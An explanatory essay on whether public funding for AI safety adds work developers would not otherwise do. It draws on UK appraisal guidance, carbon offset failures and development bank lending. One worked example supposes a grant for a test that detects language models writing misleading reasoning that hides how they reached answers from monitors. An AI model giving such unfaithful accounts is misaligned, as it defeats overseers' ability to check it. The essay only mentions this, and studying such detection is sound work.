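# Testing whether public AI safety funding changes what developers would have done anyway

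## What does it mean to say that public money changed what a developer did?

An activity is additional if, without the support it received, it would not have happened, or would have happened later, on a smaller scale or in a different form. Economists and civil servants use this idea, called additionality, to judge public spending on housing, regional industry and company research. It also applies to government support for AI safety, meaning research and testing intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of this work and have their own reasons to do it. Public money may therefore lead to new safety work, or it may pay for work the developers would have done anyway.

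Public support comes in three main kinds. A grant is money for a stated piece of research, as in the Alignment Project, through which the UK's AI Security Institute funds outside researchers. Compute credits provide free or subsidised use of cloud computing or a model, up to a set value. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a developer negotiates with a government, for example to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. It need not involve money and usually has no legal force.

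Suppose a government gives a university team £1 million to study the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The team wants to know whether that text reflects how the model reached its answer, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning will miss whatever the text leaves out. The team uses the grant to build and publish a test that detects misleading reasoning, when it would otherwise have spent two years on an unrelated subject. But a frontier developer has the same worry about its own models and may already have a group working on a similar test.

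A grant has recipient additionality if the grantee did something it would not have done without the support, as this team did. It has system additionality if it led to safety work that no developer or other funder would otherwise have supplied. If the developer would have published an equally good test in the same month, this grant has recipient additionality but not system additionality, even though the team spent every pound as it promised.

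Whether the grant changed anything depends largely on what counts as the same result. If the developer had kept its test in-house, outside researchers and rival companies would not have had it, so the university's publication gave them something new. A regulator might also trust a test more when it comes from people with no stake in the model's release. These differences are real, but almost any grant's result is unique if described narrowly enough, so the description should count only if the funder wrote it down before making the award.

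### The missing half of the comparison

The effect of support is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = outcome with support − outcome without support

Let the outcome be 1 if a given party has produced the test by a certain date and 0 if not. The effect on the university team is 1 − 0 = 1. The effect on whether anyone in the world has published such a test is 1 − 1 = 0.

The second term, the counterfactual, is what would have happened without the support. Evaluators cannot observe it, because they cannot rerun the same two years with the grant withheld. They can only estimate it, and they compare results against that estimate, which is called the baseline. Asking recipients is a weak way to get a baseline, since those who want another grant have a reason to say they could not have managed without the last one.

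In *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending before ministers approve it, the UK government asks officials to describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. Officials have to consider how people and organisations would pursue their own aims without a new policy, rather than equate business as usual with doing nothing. If they exaggerate the costs and risks of leaving things alone, government action will look better than it is. For the university grant, a fair baseline includes whatever the developer's staff, customers and insurers would have pressed it to do over the same two years.

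Before-and-after figures also don't show what a developer would have done otherwise. A developer might have 20 safety researchers when it signs a voluntary commitment and 40 a year later. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the companion guide to evaluating policies once they are running, lists other things that can affect an outcome: broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias. Most of these could help explain the increase. The company may have doubled its entire workforce that year, or a new law elsewhere may have required the extra staff. The companies that sign may also be the ones that had already decided to hire.

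Evaluators therefore look for a comparison group of similar people or organisations that did not receive the support, and use its outcome to estimate what would have happened without the support. Suppose that funded teams publish eight safety papers each and rejected applicants publish five. If the funded teams would have published seven without the money, because the panel picked the strongest applicants, then the grant caused one of the three extra papers and the panel's selection accounts for the other two. Random allocation removes this selection effect because chance decides who gets the money. Without it, evaluators have to show that the two groups were comparable, that they have enough data, and that the effect is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation.

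A programme that turns away many applicants can often meet those conditions when evaluating its effect on recipients, but rarely when evaluating its effect on the AI industry as a whole. Few companies train frontier models, they hire from one another, and a published result reaches all of them at once, so there is no separate, unfunded industry to compare them with. For cases with no equivalent comparison group, the UK government points evaluators to theory-based methods. Evaluators set out the steps by which the support should have led to the result, look for evidence at each step, and try to rule out rival explanations. This can establish that support contributed to a change, but not precisely how much. A funder may therefore have good statistics on whether its grantees did something new, but have to rely on documents and argument to judge whether the world benefited.

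### How supported work can add less than its budget

The UK government's Green Book defines deadweight as "outcomes that would have taken place without any intervention", and contrasts it with additionality, the outcomes that result from the intervention. Its example is a scheme to help an industry grow, where officials must separate the growth the scheme causes from the growth that market trends would have brought. If the university team already had a charity's money for the same study, the study would be deadweight because it would have happened without the government's £1 million.

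Crowding out happens when public spending on something causes private spending on it to fall. The developer's managers might learn of the university project, decide that it is enough to deal with the problem, and cancel a £3 million project of their own. Public money would then have changed what the developer did, but for the worse. In the opposite case, which economists call crowding in, an early result from the university might persuade the developer that the problem is tractable and lead it to spend more.

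Displacement occurs when supported work draws people, compute or attention away from similar work elsewhere, and that work is lost. The university team might hire two researchers from another safety group, whose project then stalls. Under UK government guidance, officials should assume that workers leaving other jobs will fill every job a proposal creates, unless they have compelling evidence otherwise. That rule concerns the national labour supply and does not apply unchanged to a single field of research. An engineer who leaves online advertising to work on AI safety adds to safety research but not to national employment, while one who leaves a developer's safety team may add to neither.

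Fungibility, the recipient's freedom to move its own money elsewhere once support covers a cost, is harder to see from outside. Suppose a company has budgeted £5 million for safety, including £1 million for a particular study, and then wins a £1 million grant for that study. If it spends the £1 million this frees up on another safety project, its total safety spending rises to £6 million. If it spends the money on a product launch, the total stays at £5 million and the government has in effect subsidised the launch. In both cases, the accounts and invoices will show that the grant paid for the study. To tell the two cases apart, a funder has to compare the recipient's whole budget with what it would have been without the grant.

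### From gross to net

Public appraisal in the UK combines the main deductions in one formula. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) gives it in the technical annex to its appraisal guide, which it updated in February 2026:

additionality = (1 − deadweight) × (1 − displacement)

Both terms on the right are shares between 0 and 1. The ministry uses "deadweight" to mean the share of output that the site would have produced without the intervention. Displacement is the share offset by reduced output elsewhere in the area. In the annex's worked example, a council wants £1 million to clean up a contaminated riverside site for 60 homes. Officials put deadweight at 20%, because a developer would probably have built on part of the site eventually, and displacement at 11%. The scheme's additionality is therefore 0.8 × 0.89, or about 71%.

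The same arithmetic applies to a safety programme. Suppose a government funds £10 million of research, 40% of which would have happened anyway, and a quarter of the remainder displaces other safety work.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross: all funded work | | £10m |
| Less deadweight | 40% of £10m | −£4m |
| Work the programme caused | | £6m |
| Less displacement | 25% of £6m | −£1.5m |
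| Net additional work | £10m × 0.6 × 0.75 | £4.5m |

Displacement applies only to the £6 million, because the rest of the work would have happened, and drawn in the same people, without the funding. Adding the two percentages and taking 65% off the total would give £3.5 million, which is too low. With £4.5 million of additional work, the government has paid about £2.22 for each pound's worth.

The result depends on the estimates of deadweight and displacement. With deadweight at 70% instead of 40%, the net figure falls to £2.25 million; at 10% it rises to £6.75 million. MHCLG warns that additionality is often extremely difficult to quantify in advance and suggests that analysts calculate a switching value, the level of additionality at which benefits equal costs. If each pound of new safety work brings society £3 of benefit, the £10 million programme breaks even when one third of it is additional.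 With displacement still at 25%, that happens when deadweight is about 56%. A funder who cannot say whether deadweight is 30% or 50% may still be fairly confident that it is below 56%, which is enough to decide whether to fund the programme.

Housing officials can draw on past projects. The UK government's *The additionality of housing supply interventions* (2023) examined about 100 earlier schemes through case studies and statistical modelling. It found little existing research on deadweight, and it used changes in local house prices as a proxy for displaced homes, which were hard to count. The ministry restricts the resulting default rates to housing supply schemes. AI safety funding is too new to have a comparable record, and the 40% and the quarter in the example only illustrate the method.

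The formula also does not account for a difference between research and housing. A second identical house shelters another family, but a second team that discovers the same method adds no new discovery. In the university case, the team would not have done the work otherwise, so deadweight at the level of the recipient is zero. If the developer continues its own project regardless, displacement is also zero. The formula then gives 100% additionality, even though someone else was about to produce the same result. An evaluator can correct for this by counting distinct results instead of pounds or hours, and by treating any result that another party would have produced as deadweight. To do so, the evaluator needs to know what developers are working on, which developers seldom publish in full.

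### More spending, better results and changed conduct

A pound figure for net additional work measures effort, which researchers who study company subsidies separate from its results. Cunningham, Gök and Laredo (2012), in *The Impact of Direct Support to R&D and Innovation in Firms*, a review of the evidence on grants and loans for company research and development (R&D), sort the effects into three types. Input additionality is the increase in what a firm puts in because of the support, such as money or staff. Output additionality is the increase in what comes out, such as new products or patents. Behavioural additionality is a lasting change in how the firm works. Falk's *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D Subsidies* describes these behavioural changes as permanent, suggests they may include organising research more formally, and reports evidence of them among firms that had received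 Austrian federal subsidies.

Suppose a government gives a frontier developer a grant. If the developer put more researcher hours and compute into safety as a result, that would be input additionality. If it produced a monitoring tool that catches more dangerous behaviour than the old one, that would be output additionality. If it made the tool part of every model release, and kept doing so after the grant ran out, that would be behavioural additionality. Holding back a single release for testing because a funder was watching would not count as behavioural additionality.

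Success of one type is weak evidence of success of another. The OECD's *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023), which used company records from up to 21 countries, found that one extra unit of government support was associated with about 1.4 extra units of business R&D, for both tax relief and direct funding. It found no concrete evidence of an effect on innovation in individual firms, apart from some on patenting. This may be partly because effects on innovation take longer to appear. In *The speed of the effects of publicly funded research on business*, a study of research-intensive UK firms, spending rose first, and the effects on innovation and behaviour came later. Grant programmes often require recipients to contribute their own money, so spending rises almost automatically.

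An evaluation that ends when the grant does will therefore tend to measure the inputs and miss the other effects. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* recommends that evaluators look beyond spending and output to how support influences the conduct and direction of a company's research. Direction matters especially in AI safety. A grant judged only on inputs would succeed even if the developer spent it on new work that made its models more reliable for paying customers and did nothing about dangers that are less profitable to address.

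### New work and the same work sooner

Support often changes when work happens without deciding whether it happens. In the evaluations that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, most of the evidence suggested that without support, projects would not have gone ahead or would have been slower, less thorough or less technically sophisticated. The UK government's housing research defines additionality as activity that happens only because of the intervention, or that happens earlier or on a larger scale because of it.

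Officials give projects little credit for speed. In MHCLG's flowchart for housing schemes, a project whose only claimed benefit is faster delivery is assigned deadweight of 80 to 100%. This is reasonable for housing, because a block of flats that opens a year late will still stand for its full life, so the main loss to society is the delay itself. To value that delay, officials discount future benefits at 3.5% a year, the rate in the UK government's Green Book, so a £1,000 benefit that arrives a year late is worth £966.

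A safety method may not keep its value in the same way. Suppose the university's test works on the models companies build over the next three years, and then a design change makes it useless. If the developer would have published the same test a year later, the grant created no new knowledge in the long run, but it extended the test's useful life from two years to three. A third of the test's total use is then additional, which is more than the housing flowchart's maximum of 20%. If the developer would have published only a month later, the share falls to about 3%.

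The value of that extra time also depends on what companies do during it. A year's lead is worth a lot if they release several powerful models that year and use the test on them, but almost nothing if they ignore the test until the developer's own version appears.

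## How do carbon offset programmes test for additionality, and why have the tests failed?

A carbon offset is a credit for avoiding one tonne of carbon dioxide emissions. The owner of a wind farm or a forest earns credits and sells them to a company or government, which uses them to cover its own emissions. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, the seller has cut nothing while the buyer still emits its extra tonne, so the trade adds carbon dioxide to the air. Offset programmes therefore had to judge additionality project by project before issuing any credits, and outside researchers have since checked many of those judgements.

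The biggest programme is the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. Each applicant wrote a document arguing that its project was additional, and the host country's authority, an accredited auditor and the CDM's Executive Board reviewed it in turn. Private bodies such as Verra and Gold Standard run similar schemes for companies that buy credits voluntarily, and California has one for firms under its emissions cap. According to the research review *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), the CDM had more rigorous screening and oversight than any other offset programme of its time. The CDM's failures are therefore hard to blame on a lack of procedure.

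### Four tests

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) first checks whether the law already requires the project. Applicants list the realistic ways of providing the same output, including the project itself without credits, and remove any that would be illegal. If only the project remains, it fails, because the owner would have had to do it anyway. To pass, some part of the project must go beyond what the law requires, which is called regulatory surplus. A project to capture landfill methane has no surplus if the law already requires the capture, unless the authorities systematically fail to enforce the rule and operators widely ignore it.

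This legal test is the easiest to check, because anyone can read a statute, but it gives governments a reason not to regulate. Cames and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the CDM?*, a study for the European Commission, pointed out that when a host country requires companies to cut a pollutant, those companies can no longer sell credits for cutting it. If the programme instead ignores such laws when it judges projects, it pays for cuts that the law already requires. Cames and colleagues considered the dilemma unsolvable. AI companies that were paid for testing beyond the legal minimum would likewise have a reason to lobby against raising the minimum.

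Next, applicants present an investment analysis, a barrier analysis or both. In an investment analysis, they must show that without credits the project would be unprofitable or less profitable than an alternative. In a barrier analysis, they must show that the project faces another obstacle, such as a lack of trained workers, banks that will not lend in the country or equipment that might fail in local conditions. The obstacle must leave at least one alternative to the project open, and the credits must help the project overcome it. Cames and colleagues found barrier claims subjective and hard for auditors to verify, and recommended abolishing the test for individual projects. Applicants can list obstacles for almost any new venture, and those that can be priced belong in the investment analysis.

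Common practice analysis comes last, as a check on the other tests. If similar projects already operate in the country and the applicant cannot explain what makes its own different, the project fails. Cames and colleagues thought this test potentially more objective than the investment and barrier analyses because it uses evidence about a whole industry, not just the applicant's account of itself. The CDM weakened the test by telling applicants to leave other CDM projects out of the count. A technology could therefore be used in every province and still look rare if its owners had all applied for credits.

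The CDM later also required owners to give notice, within 180 days of starting a project, that they were seeking credits. This was meant to stop them claiming credits for projects they had begun without considering the scheme. Under the looser early rules, only 36% of the projects that sought credits retroactively offered evidence that the CDM had influenced the decision to go ahead, and there were reports of backdated documents. The later rule dealt with backdating, but owners who would have gone ahead without credits can still give notice.

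### A 9% return and a 12% hurdle

Over three-quarters of CDM projects relied on investment analysis, including over 90% of renewable energy projects. For example, a power station that burns farm waste might cost £100 million to build, sell £40 million of electricity a year and spend £31 million a year on fuel and upkeep. If it runs indefinitely, the remaining £9 million is an annual return of 9%. Investors in such plants want at least 12%, known as the hurdle rate, so on these figures nobody would build it. Credits worth £4 million a year would lift the return to 13%. The programme would conclude that the project needs the credits to go ahead, and approve it.

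Now suppose that sales will really be 5% higher than the applicant reported, and running costs 5% lower.

| | As reported | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | £40m | £42m |
| Annual running costs | £31m | £29.45m |
| Return without credits | 9% | 12.55% |
| Return with credits | 13% | 16.55% |
| Verdict | Additional | Not additional |

The plant clears the hurdle rate without the credits, so they give its owner money the project didn't need. Small errors matter this much because profit is the difference between sales and costs, which are both much larger. The CDM requires applicants to vary their main assumptions and show that the conclusion holds, but varying one figure at a time could miss the problem. Raising sales alone by 5% gives a return of 11%, and cutting costs alone gives 10.55%, both below the hurdle rate.

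Applicants know their own costs far better than any reviewer does, and they gain from making their projects look unprofitable without credits. Cames and colleagues reported that some gave the CDM one version of their investment analysis and their lenders another. The CDM did not require applicants to confirm that their information was true. Applicants did become more transparent, and over 80% of projects in a random sample from 2014 supplied detailed data, compared with fewer than half in 2007. But even when reviewers can see all the inputs, they have no objective way to tell whether an owner would have used the same ones if no credits had been on offer.

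The hurdle rate is also open to question. Among Chinese wind projects, 99% used a rate of 8%, taken from 2002 and 2003 government rules for retrofitting power plants. Cames and colleagues could not establish that investors used the same figure. At a hurdle rate of 8%, the farm-waste plant would count as profitable even on its reported numbers. The test works best when credits provide most of a project's income. For large power projects they usually provide a small part, so ordinary uncertainty about fuel prices or construction costs can outweigh their effect.

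### Choosing a baseline

The additionality test decides whether a project may earn credits, and the baseline decides how many:

emission cut = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

Leakage is a form of displacement in which a project shifts emissions elsewhere, as when a timber company leaves one forest standing and cuts down another instead.

A historical baseline assumes that past rates would have continued without the project. If a forest lost 200 hectares a year over the previous decade and loses 100 a year once a project begins, the owner claims to have saved 100 hectares a year. But crop prices may have fallen in the meantime, or the police may have begun to stop illegal clearance, and the loss might have dropped to 110 hectares a year without any project.

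A project-specific baseline is a forecast for one site. It can allow for recent changes, such as a new logging permit or road, but the owner supplies much of the information and earns more credits if the forecast predicts greater carbon loss. A sector-wide baseline gives the owner less room to skew the result because it compares every project with a common figure, such as the average carbon per hectare for a type of forest in a region. However, owners who already do better than average can then earn credits without changing anything.

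Researchers who check credits afterwards can also compare the project area with similar places that had no project. They may match each plot of forest with a close equivalent elsewhere. If no single place is a good match, they can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted blend of several places. They usually choose weights that make the blend closely track the project area in the years before the project began. Suppose the best blend is 60% one forest, which lost 100 hectares a year during the project, and 40% another, which lost 125. The blend lost 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 125 = 110 hectares a year. If the project area lost 100, the project saved 10 hectares a year rather than the 100 it was credited with, so nine in ten of its credits represent no real reduction in forest loss. There are too few frontier AI developers to build a convincing blend for any one of them.

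In a 2023 study in *Science*, Thales West and colleagues used synthetic controls to assess 26 projects in six countries that sold credits for slowing deforestation. Only eight showed any evidence of reducing it. Eighteen of the 26 had published enough information to show how many credits they expected to generate by 2020, up to 89 million in total. West and colleagues estimated that 5.4 million of these, or 6.1%, corresponded to real cuts in emissions (Keerti Gopal, *Just 6 percent of carbon offsets for curbing deforestation lead to emissions reductions*, Inside Climate News, 2023).

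Verra, the largest certifier of offsets, objected to the use of synthetic controls and said the researchers had ignored a 2011 change in how the University of Maryland compiled its deforestation maps. West's team accepted the second point as useful and removed the control areas that the change might have affected, but the results held. Julia Jones, a conservation scientist who was not involved, defended synthetic controls, saying they rely on observed forest loss while the certifiers' baselines rely on forecasts.

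Researchers using this method can reach different results. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues studied many of the same forests as West and colleagues but used different control areas. For the 26 projects that both teams covered, West and colleagues estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real, while Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues estimated 18.5%. The teams' scores for individual projects were only moderately correlated, at 0.4. These studies are therefore better evidence about forest credits as a group than about any particular forest.

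### Fewer than one credit in six

That comparison comes from *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), which combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects. These projects had received almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. The paper estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission cuts. It also reviewed 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits, but used them only to help explain the results, not to calculate the 16%.

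For each project, they calculated:

share of credits that are real = (additionality × emission cut) ÷ credits issued

Additionality here runs from 0 to 1. A project with 100 credits, a cut of 40 tonnes and an additionality of 0.5 would score 20%. The studies rarely measured every part of this formula, as the last column of the table shows.

| Project type | Credits that were real | What the studies mainly checked |
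|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% | How much gas plants made with and without credits |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Forest loss compared with control areas |
| Destroying SF6, another waste gas | 16% | How much gas plants made with and without credits |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Stove use and fuel savings |
| Wind power in China | 0% | Whether the projects needed credits to be viable |
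| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Harvesting and carbon compared with control areas |

A project can be additional even if most of its credits are worthless, so it would be wrong to conclude that 84% of the projects would have happened anyway. The main study of cookstoves found that the programmes had overestimated how much people used the new stoves and how much wood they saved, but it did not examine additionality. In a separate randomised trial in India, 40% of the households that received an efficient stove also kept using the old one, and the researchers found no significant fall in firewood use. Somebody may well have handed out those stoves only because of the credits, which would make the project additional.

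Probst and colleagues also entered 0% for wind power and forest management because the studies found no statistically significant effect, but those studies could have missed a small one. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the risks that a protected forest later burns down or that two parties claim the same emissions cut. Allowing for these would lower the estimate.

Cames and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by examining the CDM's rules and how applicants had used them, then rating each type of project. They judged that 85% of the projects had a low likelihood of delivering cuts that were both additional and accurately counted, and only 2% a high likelihood. Romm and colleagues reported in 2025 that the most widely used programmes often overstated their effect by a factor of five to ten or more, and they considered the problem intractable for many of the most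 popular project types. Their review relies in part on Probst and colleagues and on Cames and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation, but it adds studies of other programmes, including Australia's.

### Wind farms that needed no help

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) identifies some non-additional projects without estimating their profits. It compares Indian wind farms built in the same state and year, which faced the same electricity prices and taxes. A farm built without credits must have looked worthwhile to its owner. A credited farm that was larger, in a windier place and closer to the grid should have looked even better, so its owner would very probably have built it without credits too.

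In 2011, for example, a company completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with CDM support at Jangi, in Gujarat. Another wind farm opened the same year without CDM support at Surajbari, ten miles away. It had a capacity of only 7.5 megawatts, stood in a less windy spot and was three miles further from a substation.

Of the 476 credited farms in the data, 257 beat at least one uncredited farm on all three measures. They accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. These figures are minimums, because other credited farms could have been profitable without credits but had no weaker uncredited farm nearby for comparison. Calel and colleagues had also picked a setting that favoured the CDM, since earlier assessments had predicted that Indian wind power would benefit greatly from it.

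The credited farms may have had costs that the researchers could not see. To test this, Calel and colleagues looked at about 200 projects that had won approval but for which they could find no matching wind farm. If owners had abandoned these as unprofitable, few should have looked obviously profitable by the three measures. Only 6.8% did, compared with 54% of the credited farms that owners built. The researchers also tried a stricter standard, under which the uncredited farm had to have half the credited farm's capacity, half its wind yield and twice its distance to the grid. More than 5 million of the original 27 million suspect credits remained suspect under that standard.

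They then simulated allocating credits to Indian wind farms by lottery. In 996 out of 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to the obviously profitable farms than the CDM had. That result is less secure than the 52%, because if credits persuaded owners to build larger farms than they otherwise would have, only part of each farm was non-additional. On the most generous version of that assumption, the lottery did better than the CDM only about 30% of the time.

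Each stage of review had its own weakness. India's authority wanted projects that would contribute most to national development, which favoured large farms in good locations. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, its member secretary said publicly that it took the "project developer at his word" on additionality. Applicants chose and paid their own auditors, who endorsed practically every project that a host country had approved. The Executive Board had to decide on nearly 15 applications per working day in its busiest year, and it approved more than 95% of the applications it received over the life of the programme.

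Calel and colleagues traced 124 unsuccessful CDM applications to wind farms that owners built anyway. These projects clearly did not need the credits, yet only 43% of them looked obviously profitable, compared with 54% of the farms the CDM accepted.

### Why a fairly good test still lets through the wrong projects

Even an honest and competent reviewer would have struggled, because many of the projects that apply would go ahead anyway. Suppose that 1,000 projects apply and 20% of them are additional. A test passes 80% of the additional projects and 30% of the rest, so it approves 160 of the 200 that need help and 240 of the 800 that do not. Only 40% of the approved projects are additional. That is double the share among applicants, but most of the money still goes to projects that did not need it.

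In general, if *p* is the share of applicants that are additional, *s* the share of these that pass and *f* the share of the others that pass, then:

additional share of approved projects = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Applicants that are additional | Additional projects that pass | Other projects that pass | Approved projects that are additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 56% |
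| 10% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 91% |

The stricter test in the second row raises the share to 56% but turns away 100 of the 200 projects that needed help, instead of 40. The last row uses the same imperfect test as the first and third, but the result is far better because most of the applicants were additional to begin with. A programme may therefore gain more from changing who can apply than from asking applicants for more paperwork. Cames et al. and Probst et al. both recommended limiting credits to project types that are likely to be additional.

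Without intervention, the pool of applicants tends to get worse through adverse selection, in which those who need support least find it easiest to apply and qualify. An owner with a profitable project can afford consultants and can wait for a decision. Under California's rules for forest credits, the baseline was often the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. If that average was 100 tonnes and a forest already held 130, its owner could claim 30 tonnes a hectare for carrying on as before. One of the studies that Probst and colleagues included looked at 90 projects under these rules and found that the enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades beforehand.

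Adverse selection can also make a project appear to raise emissions when its owner promised to cut them. In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), Chen, Ryan and Xu reported that Chinese manufacturers with CDM projects, such as equipment to recover waste heat, had forecast a 20% fall in their emissions. Instead, their emissions rose by 49% over four years, compared with 25% at firms whose proposals the CDM rejected. The researchers' model attributes 70% of the 49% rise to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part, and the rest to firms using their more efficient equipment to expand production. The rejected applicants were a poor comparison group on their own because the approved firms were already growing faster.

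### Paid to destroy a gas

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make a common refrigerant. Destroying it costs money and earns nothing except credits, so a factory has little other reason to do it unless the law requires it. Projects that destroy HFC-23 easily pass an investment test, and they should. But because the gas is so potent, each tonne destroyed earned many credits and cost little to destroy. The credits became worth much more than the refrigerant, and some Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to produce more waste gas.

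Researchers detected this by looking at how plants' output of waste gas changed when the credits they could earn changed. Two plants in the CDM produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Russian plants in a sister programme, Joint Implementation, abruptly increased their output of waste gas once doing so could earn them more credits. The increases were largest for SF6, which reached up to 85 times the UN climate science panel's default values for waste generation. Probst and colleagues estimated the share of credits that were real by dividing the amount of gas that plants would probably have made without credits by the amount they made with them. For example, if a plant made 100 tonnes but would have made 68 without credits, the real share is 68%.

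This is a perverse incentive, a reward that encourages more of the problem it pays people to solve. The additionality test could not prevent it, because destroying the gas was additional. The fault was in the baseline, which rose with the factory's own output of waste. The CDM's Executive Board later revised the method, and Cames and colleagues judged that the new rules for HFC-23 had dealt with the problem. But the rules were little tested in practice, because demand for credits had collapsed and most of the plants had stopped issuing them before they could use the new method.

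### The defenders' replies and the newest rules

Some defenders argue that counting projects one at a time misses wider benefits. Building a credited wind farm might give engineers training and banks experience of lending to such projects, making the next farm possible without credits. Calel and colleagues could not rule this out, but they calculated that, to make up for the credits given to farms that would have been built anyway, each credit given to the remaining farms would have had to cut 2.12 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of one. Even if all the remaining farms were additional themselves, they would also need to have caused half of India's uncredited wind capacity to be built.

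Others point out that forests need the money. Jones wanted more investment in conservation that works and did not want the studies to lead funders to withdraw. Her argument supports paying for forests, but it does not show that a buyer can count the payment as cancelling its own emissions. Romm and colleagues describe an alternative, the contribution claim, in which a company says it helped pay for a project but subtracts nothing from its own emissions total. If the project's effect were overestimated, the company would waste some money, but the overestimate would not excuse any pollution.

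Better measurement can also help. Among cookstove methods, the Gold Standard one that meters fuel or stove use directly has the lowest risk of issuing too many credits. Verra and Gold Standard have stopped accepting new wind projects in most countries. But owners who fail one programme's test can try another, and the newer Global Carbon Council still accepts wind projects.

In 2023 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an industry-backed body, published principles for telling good credits from bad, and it has since used them to approve or reject programmes' methods. In November 2024 two members of its expert panel, one a former co-chair, resigned over its approval of forestry methods that they thought did not deal adequately with additionality, excess credits or the risk that stored carbon would later be released. Sales of voluntary credits had already fallen from $2.1 billion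 in 2021 to $723 million in 2023, after critical studies and press investigations but before the council's approvals could have had much effect.

The rules of the UN's successor to the CDM, under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, call for baselines below business as usual, which should allow some margin for error. In the forest example, setting the baseline 10% below the historical rate would reduce the claimed saving from 100 hectares a year to 80, when the true figure is 10. A margin of that size would help with modest overestimates, but a project that changes almost nothing would still receive far too much credit.

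The Paris system also makes host countries bear the consequences of approving worthless credits. Under the CDM, the host country had no emissions target of its own, so it lost nothing by approving them. Countries now have national targets, and a country that authorises credits for use towards another country's target must add the same amount of emissions back to its own accounts. If the credited cut never happened, the host must make a real cut elsewhere to meet its target. This gives it a reason to be careful, as long as its target is demanding enough to require real cuts.

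There is no good evidence yet that the new rules produce better credits. Governments finalised much of the Paris market's rulebook at their November 2024 summit, but according to Romm and colleagues they did not substantially address the quality problem. In the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), the three reviewers dismissed the Article 6 rules as restating "long-ignored tenets of carbon market development". Governments had also agreed in 2021 to carry an estimated 3 billion tonnes of old CDM credits into the new system.

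### Which failures need a tradable credit?

A government wastes its money when it gives an ordinary grant to a project that would have happened anyway, but an offset programme that makes the same mistake also gives the buyer permission to pollute. For the Chinese manufacturers, Chen, Ryan and Xu estimated the gains from trade at $7 a tonne for the sellers and $14 for the European buyers, against climate damage of $89. They put the total loss to the world at about $65 billion.

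Trading also weakens the usual pressure from buyers for quality, because a buyer who needs to cover a tonne of emissions can use a bad credit as easily as a good one and will usually pay less for it. The bodies that issue credits earn fees on each one and compete for projects, so strict rules can lose them business. A research funder that intends to use a study's results has more reason to care whether they are good.

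Most of the other failures could occur under any subsidy. Grant applicants also know more than the funder about what they would do without the grant, and those with the strongest plans may find it easiest to win. In some of the 51 studies of uncredited projects, landowners who had no intention of clearing their forest signed up to be paid for protecting it. The arithmetic of the imperfect test is the same for grants as for credits. Auditors paid by applicants would be a risk in any scheme.

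Perverse incentives can also arise without trading, when a payment grows with the size of the problem. A government that paid refrigerant factories directly for each tonne of HFC-23 they destroyed would have invited the same abuse if it paid well above cost. Similarly, if a funder paid an AI company for every dangerous flaw it fixed, the company would have less reason to avoid creating flaws.

Safety grants are not normally tradable, so funding work that would have happened anyway mostly just wastes money. A voluntary commitment could do more damage if a government accepted it in place of a binding rule. A developer that promised only what it already planned to do would escape regulation without changing its behaviour, much as a polluter avoids cutting its emissions by buying credits for reductions that would have happened anyway.

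## What can development banks prove about the investments they back?

Like sellers of credits, development banks have to show that their money makes a difference. Governments set them up to lend to, or buy shares in, companies in poorer countries, and together they invest about $90 billion a year. Most have to cover their own costs, so they invest on roughly commercial terms. This narrows their choice of projects. A project has to be good enough to repay the bank, but if it is also good enough for private investors, the bank may just be taking their place.

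Under its founding articles, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, may not finance a project if it thinks that "sufficient private capital could be obtained on reasonable terms". A public lender that crowds out private ones may also hold back the local banks and investors that a developing country needs. In addition, OECD rules let donor countries count these investments as foreign aid only if the investments are additional.

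### Better terms and other kinds of help

Development banks claim two kinds of additionality. Financial additionality means providing money on terms the market does not offer, such as a longer loan, a loan in local currency or a share purchase that no private investor would make. It also covers bringing private lenders into a deal they would otherwise avoid. Non-financial additionality means providing something besides money, such as advice, environmental standards or reassurance to other investors that the government will not suddenly change the rules.

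Staff at the International Finance Corporation (IFC) have to state what they expect it to add before the board approves an investment. *International Finance Corporation Additionality in Middle-Income Countries* (2023), by the World Bank's independent evaluators, presents a wind project in one middle-income country as an example of good practice. IFC staff proposed a loan of up to 13 years, noting that in the previous 12 months companies there had received only one loan in dollars from a group of lenders, and none in local currency. They also expected the IFC's presence to reassure investors worried about regulation, and promised to help the owners manage environmental and social risks.

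The evidence makes it plausible that no private lender would have matched the loan, but the owners might still have built the wind farm without it. *The Elusive Quest for Additionality* (Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel, 2021) points out that a company may prefer a long loan from a development bank but make do with a shorter private one if it has to. Some development banks charge more than private lenders to prove that they offer something extra. But the borrower may be paying for the political protection that comes with a public lender, and a loan with that protection can crowd out private lenders even at a higher price.

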